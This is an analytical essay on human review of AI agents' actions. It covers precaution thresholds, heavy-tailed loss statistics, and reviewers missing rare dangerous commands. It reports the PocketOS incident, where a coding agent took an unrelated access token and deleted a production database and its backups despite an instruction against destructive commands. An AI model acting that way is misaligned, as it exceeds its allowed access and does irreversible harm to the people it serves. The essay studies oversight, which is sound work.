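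An earlier version by Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) describes their method in detail. They measure the severity of a disease from 0 to 1, using American figures for deaths and disability, and treat it as the harm per patient of rejecting a drug that works. For the harm of approving a useless drug, they use the average harm from medical treatment, 0.07 on the same scale. They assume that a new drug is as likely to work as not, then find the trial size and pass mark that minimise the expected harm.

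| Disease | Severity | Best share of useless drugs to let through | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. By this standard, the usual limit is much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. Trials for deadly diseases should also be smaller, because each extra patient delays an effective drug for everyone else.

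The model uses the same logic as the refusal threshold. For pancreatic cancer, the lost benefit is 0.71 and the harm is 0.07, so a regulator should refuse a drug only if the chance that it doesn't work is above 91 per cent. For prostate cancer, the threshold is about 42 per cent.

A reviewer of an AI agent's proposals can use the same reasoning to accept more risk from an urgent repair than from routine cleanup. But the model gives every drug the same average harm, so it can't represent a drug as unusually harmful as thalidomide. It shows how thresholds should vary with the benefit, but doesn't test whether a few enormous losses justify strictness.

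The FDA has since issued guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) points out that the first design method in the guidance still starts from the rate of false approvals.

### Why the harm of a refusal is hard to see

If a drug injures people after approval, the public can see the patients, hear their families testify and identify the official who signed the form. If the agency refuses a drug that would have saved lives, those patients die of their disease, as they would have if the drug had never existed, and neither they nor their doctors can know who would have recovered.

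This difference affects what officials fear. Seidman quotes a 1970s FDA commissioner as saying that Congress had held too many hearings on drug approvals to count, but that the agency could not find one in its history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug.

Suppose a reviewer expects full blame for harm but counts only a tenth of the benefit that a refusal loses. If a proposal has a benefit of 50 dollars and a possible loss of 1,000, the probability of harm at which the reviewer refuses falls from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The reviewer will turn down many proposals worth approving, while believing that each refusal was prudent.

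For AI agents, the strength of this bias depends on who holds the veto. A person who reviews their own agent wants the job done and notices when a refusal delays it. A security officer who reviews other people's agents is in much the same position as the FDA, because the harm from a wrong refusal falls on colleagues, who may never hear of the refusal.

### When precaution points both ways

Strictness can also cause deaths by being expensive. Sunstein's 2002 essay against universal precaution, *The Paralyzing Principle*, discusses a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water that would cost more than 200 million dollars a year. The limit might save over 100 lives a year, or as few as six. But spending makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to be less healthy. On one disputed estimate, regulation causes a death for every 7 million dollars it costs, so the limit might also cause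 nearly 30 deaths a year. Since people might die either way, a policy of avoiding every possible death would rule out both adopting the limit and rejecting it.

Defenders of precaution can reply that it corrects for the neglect of remote dangers. Sunstein accepts that it sometimes does, but points out that people may also neglect those whom precaution could hurt, such as the poor people who might gain most from genetically modified crops.

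A few rare cases can account for most of the benefits, just as they can for losses. Mulligan finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits because it improved health and changed the course of the economy. An agency could approve ordinary drugs sensibly for decades and still lose most of the value of its work by refusing one such proposal.

Suppose that, in the false-alarm example, one of the 100,000 proposals would lose 10 million dollars and another would earn 10 million. If the reviewer has a 1 per cent chance of refusing the valuable one, as with any other good proposal, the expected loss from refusing it is only 100,000 dollars. But if the reviewer tends to refuse anything unusual, and so has an 80 per cent chance of refusing each of the two, the expected gain from blocking the bad one is cancelled by the expected loss from blocking the good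 one. The ordinary false rejections then leave review 50,000 dollars in deficit before wages. Precaution doesn't help here because the reviewer can't tell an extraordinary opportunity from a disaster.

Most refusals do less damage than this, because the proposer can come back with better evidence, as Merrell kept doing. That gives a veto an advantage over an irreversible approval, but only when the proposal can still work later. A patient may die before the second application, and approving an agent's proposal to shut out an intruder is useless the next morning, when the data have already been stolen.

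### Whether early safety makes later failures worse

Refusals might also cause harm later. In *AI safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue that some safety measures increase danger by postponing an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse it and let her break a few bones now.

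Their argument has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting only events directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect the system to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of the system at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

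Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures such as sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door, because these don't help the danger grow. A veto on a single action seems to belong with them, since stopping an agent from deleting an archive doesn't make the agent more capable. A reader on the forum LessWrong made a similar objection about pauses in AI development, a leading safety proposal that doesn't resemble chalk. The first premise is also doubtful for most agents, which couldn't kill 10,000 people. But a less deadly failure does become almost certain over enough actions if the reviewer's catch rate stays fixed.

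The third premise can still hold if owners give more freedom to agents with clean records. Suppose an agent has a spending limit of 1,000 dollars, which its owner raises by 4 per cent after every month without a loss and resets to 1,000 dollars after a loss. Each month, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of making a mistake that would lose the full limit. A reviewer catches 80 per cent of these mistakes.

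| Arrangement | Average loss per month |
|---|---|
| No review | 238 dollars |
| Review | 1,000 dollars |
| Review, with the limit never above 5,000 dollars | 101 dollars |
| Review, with the limit also reset after a vetoed mistake | 48 dollars |

In the second arrangement, review makes the outcome four times worse. Losses come every 25 months on average instead of every five, so the limit has much longer to grow, and a few very long runs without a loss end in enormous losses. Loss sizes roughly follow a power law in both cases, but the veto lowers the tail index from 5.7 to 1.04, which makes the tail heavy.

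The result depends on how fast the owner's trust grows. If the limit rises by 3 per cent a month instead of 4, review cuts the average loss from 227 dollars a month to 143, although each loss is about three times as large.

The last two rows of the table show two ways an owner can avoid the problem. A cap stops the agent's power from growing without end. Resetting the limit after a vetoed mistake works even better, because the agent then gains freedom no faster than it would without review, and the reviewer still prevents four-fifths of the losses. With resets, the owner learns from mistakes that the reviewer stopped before they caused any loss. Cappelen and colleagues' doubt that learning from failure can rescue safety measures therefore doesn't apply here. They reason that if safety makes one climb worse, it should make every climb worse. But resetting requires the owner to know which vetoes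 stopped real mistakes, and an owner who can't tell these from false alarms will need the cap.

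## Whether losses from AI actions are heavy-tailed

Whether a strict reviewer is worth the lost benefits depends on how often enormous losses occur. There is no large public record of losses from AI agents' mistakes. The closest evidence comes from insurance claims for cyber incidents and from studies of AI incidents and agents' actions, but researchers have measured the tail of the loss distribution only for the insurance claims.

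### How to identify a heavy tail

If losses follow a power law, a graph of the share of losses above each size is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and its slope is −α. Researchers have often estimated α by fitting a line to such a graph. Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, show that this gives biased results and that maximum likelihood is far more reliable. That method picks the α under which the observed losses would have been most probable. For n losses above a minimum m, it gives

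α ≈ n / [ln(L₁/m) + … + ln(Lₙ/m)]

with a standard error of roughly α/√n. An estimate of 1.1 from 25 losses has a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.5. At 1.5, the worst 1 per cent of cases cause 22 per cent of the total loss, while at 0.7 the average loss is infinite. A company with 25 recorded losses therefore can't tell how much of its risk lies in the worst few.

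The formula gives a value for α even if the losses don't follow a power law. To check the fit, researchers measure the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve, then do the same for many artificial data sets drawn from that curve. If the real gap is larger than over 90% of the artificial ones, a power law is implausible. They also compare how probable the data are under the power law and under a rival curve. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman warn that this comparison is inconclusive if chance could easily explain the difference. Even when one curve is clearly better than the other, it may still fit the data badly.

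The usual alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. The table compares a power law with a lognormal whose median is about $135, counting only losses above $1,000.

| Share of these losses above | Power law, α = 1 | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 dollars | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 dollars | 1 in 100 | 1 in 320 |
| 1 million dollars | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 36,000 |
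| 10 million dollars | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 14 million |

Suppose a company has recorded 100 such losses. The power law and the lognormal both predict that ten will be above 10,000 dollars, and under either curve it would not be surprising if none were above 100,000 dollars. But a loss above 10 million dollars is about 1,400 times as likely under the power law, and the average loss is infinite, compared with about 5,300 dollars under the lognormal. Under both curves, an extremely large total most likely comes from a single very large loss, but the company can't work out from its own records how much to pay to prevent one.

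### The measured tail of cyber losses

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied insurance claims from 2020 to 2024. They used a language model to pick out claims with a shared cause, such as a faulty software update that hit many companies at once. This gave them over 150 incidents with at least two victims each, covering more than 5,000 claims. When they checked 600 claims by hand, they found four errors.

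Insurers pay nothing below a deductible and no more than a limit, so their payouts don't show the true size of the largest losses. Henderson and colleagues therefore measured each incident by its number of victims, giving more weight to claims from years with fewer claims. The four incidents in the period known to have cost about a billion dollars or more are all in the top ten by this measure, so victim counts seem to track losses at least roughly.

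The estimated tail index is 0.74 (the paper reports 1.74, the exponent of the density), so an incident ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. The power law passed the test of fit, with about half of the artificial data sets fitting worse than the real one. A lognormal and a power law with an exponential cut-off, which makes extreme incidents rarer, both fitted slightly better on average, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case.

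Henderson and colleagues then extended the curve beyond the data. The largest incident in the claims was the breach of MOVEit, a file-transfer program. They estimate that an incident 100 times as large would cost up to about $200 billion and happen once every 206 years on average. This projection is very uncertain, since the waiting time had a standard deviation of 621 years when they resampled the data. The curve also predicts an incident ten times the size of MOVEit every 28 years, whereas an earlier list of cyber catastrophes has nine in the 28 years to 2026. They reply that most of the losses on that list came before 2005 and that victim counts match dollar losses only loosely.

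The number of companies limits how large an incident can be. Because the tail index is below 1, the share of harm in the tail depends heavily on that limit. The worst 1 per cent of incidents account for 43 per cent of the expected number of victims if the largest possible incident is 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and 84 per cent if it is 100,000 times the size.

Dollar losses may also have a thinner tail than victim counts. If the total loss grows only as the number of victims to the power 0.7, the tail index for dollars is 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the average loss is finite even without a cap. Some evidence supports such an effect. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger, and they describe how companies switched off their computers as news of the NotPetya attack spread.

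The study leaves out incidents with a single victim, and most mistakes by one company's agent would have only one. It is therefore better evidence about what might happen if copies of the same agent failed at many companies at the same time.

### Fewer AI incidents, larger losses

For AI, the frequency of incidents is easier to track than their size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, compares an index of incidents with an index of usage. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose 3.8-fold and usage rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 per cent. This ratio still falls in 44 of the 45 recalculations that omit one or two data sources.

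However, the incident index combines press reports, lawsuits, banned accounts and actions against harmful content. Much of it concerns people misusing chatbots, not agents making mistakes. Trout and colleagues say the data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions.

Even if incidents per use really had fallen by 80 per cent, the expected loss per use would not fall if the average loss per incident had risen fivefold. Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses are growing. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were suing AI companies for wrongful death.

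More incidents are likely to produce a larger maximum loss even if the distribution stays the same, so a rising maximum doesn't show that the tail has become heavier. Under a power law, the typical size of the largest of n losses grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so 3.8 times as many incidents would raise it about 2.4-fold at α = 1.5 and 3.8-fold at α = 1. The increase from one refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than that, but these are selected cases, and a sum in a lawsuit is not a measured loss.

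Trout and colleagues say only that losses from agents could become heavy-tailed if people do little to control the worst risks. They point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one defect could hit thousands of insured businesses at once. That is a good reason to expect a heavy tail across the economy, but it is still a projection, and a single company can learn little from it about how its own losses are distributed.

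### What is known about agents' actions

Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls classed 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible and found that 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude, Anthropic's model, made these judgements by reading each call together with the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. When researchers checked by hand, the calls Claude had labelled as having nobody involved were nearly always labelled correctly, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. The 73 per cent is therefore an upper bound on involvement, and involvement doesn't necessarily mean that a person approved the call. A person appeared to be involved in 67 per cent of calls in complex tasks, where mistakes are harder to spot, compared with 87 per cent in the simplest tasks.

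If 0.8 per cent is typical, an agent that makes 100,000 proposals a year takes 800 irreversible actions. At 1.50 dollars per review, a person could check all of them for 1,200 dollars. But this works only if software can recognise an irreversible action before it happens, and Claude's classifications don't show that it can. And most of the 800 might be harmless emails.

The study can't show how large the losses would be. Claude rated the risk of each call from 1 to 10, but Anthropic published only average ratings for groups of similar calls and left out groups with too few customers. Both steps hide the rare extremes that matter for a tail index. Many of the riskiest calls appeared to be tests, such as simulated thefts of data.

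Anthropic graded Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3 per cent contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. This shows that serious accidents happen, but not how often they happen in ordinary use, because all the sessions had been flagged. The grades also can't be used to calculate a tail index, because an action graded 9 might do twice as much harm as one graded 8, or a thousand times as much.

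### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a separate version of the system for testing. The company's founder described the incident in a post the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. To do this, it took an access token from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. In nine seconds, one command deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

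Railway's API carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and Crane doesn't mention any prompt in Cursor that would have let a person refuse it. The only safeguard was a written instruction telling the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.

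In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab says that everything was eventually recovered. Railway kept disaster backups at another site, although the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Anyone deleting the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, and Railway has now added that delay to deletion commands sent by software. Crane says that Railway had no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice clear.

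A reviewer would have had a fair chance of stopping this command, because deleting a volume had nothing to do with the agent's task. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so it did not show that the volume held production data. The 48-hour delay would have worked even if nobody had seen the danger beforehand, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss.

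The case also shows how hard it is to record the size of a loss. A record based on Crane's post would list three months of lost data, while one based on Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, which reported the recovery, would list a few days of disruption and the cost of repairing the accounts.

### Ordinary correction

Most of the value of oversight may lie in ordinary correction, such as telling an agent that it has misunderstood the request or chosen a clumsy method, rather than in preventing cases like PocketOS. Each correction saves a little, and there are many of them. Anthropic's data on why people interrupt Claude Code support this view. In 32 per cent of cases, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing serious damage isn't among the common reasons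 Anthropic lists.

Claude Code users also reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. A plan sets out the agent's approach to a whole task, so rejecting it can redirect hours of work. A permission prompt usually concerns a single command, and after a refusal the agent typically keeps its goal and looks for another way to take that step.

Many users may well approve prompts by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the low rate for prompts, but the comparison with plans is weak evidence for this. People can object to a plan on grounds of taste, whereas they rarely have any reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. Users have also switched off many prompts. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions began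 with permission checks bypassed.

The two rates aren't enough to determine which kind of refusal is worth more. Suppose users give an agent 1,000 tasks, each with one plan and 20 permission prompts. At Anthropic's rates, they reject 390 plans and 600 prompts. If rejecting a plan saves 20 minutes of work at $90 an hour, the plan rejections are worth $11,700. The prompt refusals are worth $1,200 if each one usually saves $2.

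Now suppose one of the 20,000 commands would destroy valuable data, and the user has a 10 per cent chance of refusing it. The prompts are then worth more than the plans if the data are worth over 105,000 dollars. If the chance of refusal is 50 per cent, the threshold falls to 21,000 dollars.

Plans and prompts also don't divide neatly into ordinary and catastrophic cases. A user who rejects a plan to rebuild a database from scratch may prevent a disaster before the agent has written any dangerous commands, yet think of the rejection as a routine correction.

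Experienced users of Claude Code rely less on approving actions in advance and more on interrupting. In Anthropic's study, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to find it more useful to watch the work and step in than to approve each action. But experience is a poor guide to losses that most users have never suffered, so these figures can't show that the approval prompts were worthless. A company can still justify some oversight by the work it saves, without knowing anything about the tail of the loss distribution.

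### Harm that no single proposal causes

Some harms build up through many steps, each acceptable on its own. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control of its economy, culture and governments this way. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over more of that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and any company or country that holds back loses ground to its competitors. Each decision to replace a person with an AI system may look sensible to whoever approves it.

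Suppose each approved step brings 5 dollars of benefit, while k steps together do k²/1,000 dollars of harm. The first step does a tenth of a cent of harm, so a reviewer who judges every step as if it were the first approves them all. After 10,000 steps, the total benefit is 50,000 dollars and the total harm is 100,000 dollars. The reviewer should have stopped after 2,500 steps, when the net gain was 6,250 dollars and the next step would have added about 5 dollars of harm, as much as its benefit.

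A reviewer who knew the running total could have stopped there with an ordinary veto. The mistake is judging each proposal alone. Anthropic's 0.8 per cent figure has the same weakness because its study looked at tool calls one at a time. A thousand edits that are each easy to undo can together leave a program that nobody understands well enough to restore.

Even a running total may not be enough in the case that worries Kulveit and colleagues, because a company that refuses the next step does little to stop its competitors from taking it. Their argument is also a projection, and nobody yet knows how much of the harm from AI will build up this way.

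### What records would settle the question

To measure how much of the value comes from rare vetoes, companies would have to record the loss from each harmful proposal, how much of it they later recovered, and whether a person had a chance to refuse the proposal. They would also need to record the total number of proposals and regularly check a random sample of approved ones, because otherwise they would count only the harm that somebody noticed. They would need to give losses with a common cause a shared label so that they don't count 500 copies of one mistake as 500 independent events.

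The comparison between the power law and the lognormal shows roughly how many records this would take. Among 2,000 losses above 1,000 dollars, the power law predicts 20 above 100,000 dollars and the lognormal predicts about six, a difference that chance would rarely produce. A company in the running example has only ten losses above 1,000 dollars a year, so it would need 200 years to collect 2,000 records. Two hundred similar companies could collect that many together in one year.

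Trout and colleagues propose a shared database of this kind that would also include near misses. They point to American anaesthetists, who have worked with insurers to study pooled malpractice claims and develop safer practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues say many people regard the project as a major reason.

Successful vetoes would be the hardest entries to complete, because someone has to estimate a loss that never happened. For some commands, a company could run the refused proposal on a disposable copy of its systems and work out what the damage would have cost.

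## Whether people notice the rare dangerous proposal

A veto is useless if the reviewer doesn't recognise the dangerous proposal. Sceptics think the case for human review fails here, because the proposals that make a veto valuable are so rare that reviewers are likely to miss them. A reviewer who has approved 2,000 harmless commands in a row has learned, correctly, that commands are usually harmless, and so gives less attention to the next one, even if it deletes an archive. If the sceptics are right, many real reviewers are like Anna in the running example, who catches common small harms but approves the worst one.

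### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct test comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

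Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 per cent by only about two points either way, but other uncertainties are larger. The testers had nothing of their own at risk, and people may reasonably care less about a machine they know exists only for a test. Anthropic also sells the automated check and published the results to explain why it was making that check the default.

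The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because no group of testers saw dangerous commands often. Some may have approved the command because they didn't understand it. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests that habit matters, but people who approve quickly may also get through more prompts, which could explain part of the fall. Anthropic gives no figure for how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones.

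### The prevalence effect

Psychologists have studied rarity on its own, mostly by asking people to search pictures for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour in an X-ray. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

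Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a model in which people miss rare targets for two reasons. They demand more evidence before they report a target, and they give up the search sooner. Eye-tracking studies support the second reason. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer. A reviewer of commands might similarly read the first few words of a long line and skip the rest.

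The first cause is a change in response bias, not in sensitivity, and a small model shows how much harm it can do. Suppose each proposal gives the reviewer an impression of danger. For harmless proposals the impressions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and for harmful ones the average is 3. The reviewer refuses whenever the impression is above a threshold t. If a share p of proposals is harmful and the reviewer simply wants to make as few errors as possible, the best threshold is

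t = 3/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3

The threshold rises as harm becomes rarer. The average of 3 makes the model match Wolfe's result when half of the cases are harmful.

| Share of cases that are harmful | Misses in the model | Misses in Wolfe's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 16% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 30% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | not tested |

The model's reviewer can tell harmful from harmless proposals equally well in every row. Real people moved their thresholds less than the model suggests, but in the same direction.

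The rise in misses is sensible if all errors are equally bad. If a miss costs L and a false rejection costs B, the best threshold is instead

t = 3/2 + ln((1 − p)B / (pL)) / 3

In the running example, the worst proposal occurs once in 100,000 proposals and costs 10 million dollars, while a good one is worth 200 dollars. The best threshold is then about 1.7, at which the reviewer misses the disaster 10 per cent of the time and refuses 4 per cent of good proposals. Sceptics can therefore accept the arithmetic of expected loss. They object that people set their threshold largely by how often they meet danger, when they should also consider how much it would cost.

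The largest review of the evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a task with rare targets (1 to 30 per cent of trials) and one with targets in about half of the trials. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift in threshold was no smaller for radiologists and airport screeners than for novices.

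The average may be too high. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the qualifying comparisons. Most of the rare-target tasks had a target in 2 to 5 per cent of trials, so they provide little evidence about how people would respond to one dangerous proposal in 100,000.

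### Feedback after every decision

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after each decision whether they were right makes them do worse when targets are rare. Compared with no feedback, feedback on every trial increased the shift in threshold by almost one standard deviation, although the estimate is imprecise (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 1.86). Their explanation is that when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people become even more convinced that there never is. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on those came from one publication.

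Without feedback, people sometimes flag items more often, not less, as clear cases become rare. In some tasks where they sort items one at a time, they start to count milder cases as members of the category. A reviewer who no longer encounters dangerous commands might then start refusing slightly unusual ones. In picture searches, withholding feedback has usually reduced or removed the bias towards answering "nothing there" without reversing it.

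Approving an agent's commands probably resembles the task with feedback. After each approval, the developer sees the command run and the work continue, which seems to confirm that approving was right. Nobody appears to have tested whether this makes developers less willing to refuse a command. If it does, routine successes make them worse at stopping the rare dangerous command.

### Remedies and their price

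Many obvious remedies have failed, including making people wait before they can answer, showing a picture in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out areas they haven't looked at (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). One early study suggested that people were pressing the "absent" button out of habit and that letting them correct the answer solved the problem, but Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, report that other researchers could not reproduce this. An "are you sure?" box after each approval may therefore achieve little, because it only helps people who have already noticed the danger.

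Changing the question is a more promising idea. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the prevalence effect disappeared when people picked the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. But the effect came back when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item was a target. Similarly, a reviewer asked to pick the riskiest of the day's 50 commands might pick the dangerous one and still approve it.

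Becker and colleagues had people search for a letter T among similar shapes. The experimenters mixed in probes, which are extra trials with a planted target, and told people after each one where the target was. In a version with two possible targets and 32 participants, people found 68.0 per cent of the real targets without probes and 75.6 per cent with them. False alarms did not rise, but they were already so rare in this easy task that a small change would have been hard to detect.

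The benefit depended on what the probes looked like. When every probe contained the same one of the two targets, people got better at finding that target but not the other. Eye tracking showed that this was because the probes drew people's eyes towards shapes that resembled the planted target, without making them inspect more of the picture. A company whose only probes were fake deletion commands might therefore train its reviewers to notice deletions but not commands that publish private data.

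In that version, a quarter of all trials were probes. To match this in the running example, a company would need about 33,000 fake proposals a year, which would cost 50,000 dollars to review. If the chance of stopping the worst proposal rose by the same 7.6 percentage points, the gain would be 760,000 dollars. The probes are therefore well worth their cost if the company can guess what the worst proposal will look like, but they may gain nothing if it can't.

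Other remedies lower the threshold for raising an alarm, which reduces misses but increases false alarms. Kunar and colleagues asked people without medical training to look for tumours in 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained one. After each block of mammograms, the researchers falsely told one group that they were missing about 40 per cent of the cancers, while most people missed 20 per cent. This group missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but raised more false alarms. When the researchers falsely told people that they were doing badly on both kinds of error, they raised more false alarms and did not miss significantly fewer cancers. A company would also find it hard to keep up such a lie for long.

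In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found an honest way to do something similar. They ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The task was to spot cancerous blood cells, which made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. A third of the images people saw were test images with known answers, and people received feedback only on those. Cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the test images for some groups and half for others.

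When the test images matched the real rate of cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 per cent of the non-cancerous ones. With balanced test images, they missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, even though the images they needed to label were the same.

The best result came from asking for probabilities. Some groups used a slider to say how likely a cell was to be cancerous. Epping and colleagues first adjusted each person's answers using the test images, then averaged nine answers for each image, and finally corrected the average p with the formula

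ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

where f is the corrected probability, and α and β are the values that best fit the test images. If α and β are both 1, for example, an average of 30 per cent becomes 54 per cent, and the label changes from harmless to cancerous. The groups needed such a correction because they were too cautious about saying "cancer". In one set of labels, about three-quarters of the images with an average between 29 and 43 per cent were in fact cancerous. After the correction, the crowd missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3 per cent of the rest. Nine people who simply voted yes or no missed 28 per cent.

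Correcting only each individual's answers raised the miss rate to nearly 60 per cent, because one person's test images gave too little information. The method therefore needs several reviewers per case and many cases with known answers. A company might be able to do this for a few hundred irreversible actions a year, but not for every command.

Selecting better reviewers may reduce misses without adding false alarms. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task with rare targets and a set of short tests. Five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and performance when targets were common, together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets. The better searchers generally took longer before answering "absent". In an earlier study they cite, 3 of 40 people found none of the rare targets and 8 found them all. If reviewers of agents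 vary as widely, choosing the right reviewers could matter more than any training. But the students were looking for letters, and a reviewer also has to know what a command does to notice that it is bad.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 per cent of dangerous proposals, and either can stop a proposal. If their misses are independent, both will miss 9 per cent of dangerous proposals (0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same ones, the pair will miss 30 per cent, the same as one reviewer alone.

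When dangerous proposals are rare, both reviewers need stronger signs of danger before they flag one. If a company tested them on a sample in which half the proposals were dangerous, and each missed 7 per cent of those, it would expect the pair to miss only 0.5 per cent. In real work, the pair would miss 9 per cent even if the reviewers' errors were independent. Their errors also tend to overlap, because proposals that look only mildly suspicious often get past both of them.

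In *Errors in visual search*, Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024) measured how far misses overlap by showing people the same pictures twice. They compared the share of target letters missed both times with the product of the two miss rates, which is the share expected if misses were random. When the letters were clear, the two figures were almost equal. When the letters were faint against a noisy background, people were more likely to miss the same ones again. A second look is therefore most useful for dangers that are obvious once someone reads the command. The same person did both searches, and half of the pictures contained a target, so results may differ for two people looking for rare targets.

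Mammogram screening provides data on how much a second reviewer helps. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports on a programme in which one reader detected 87.8 per cent of cancers and two readers detected 94.8 per cent, with hardly any increase in false alarms. The second reader thus caught a little over half of the cancers the first missed. If their misses had been independent, the second reader would have caught nearly nine-tenths of them, bringing total detection to 98.5 per cent. Disagreements went to discussion or a third opinion, which could overrule the reader who was right, and this may explain part of the shortfall.

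Laboratory results conflict on whether a second searcher catches what the first misses. Chen and Howe (2016) report in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that Wolfe's group found in 2007 that when one searcher in a pair missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. In a later mammogram task described in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, pairs missed significantly fewer targets than single readers.

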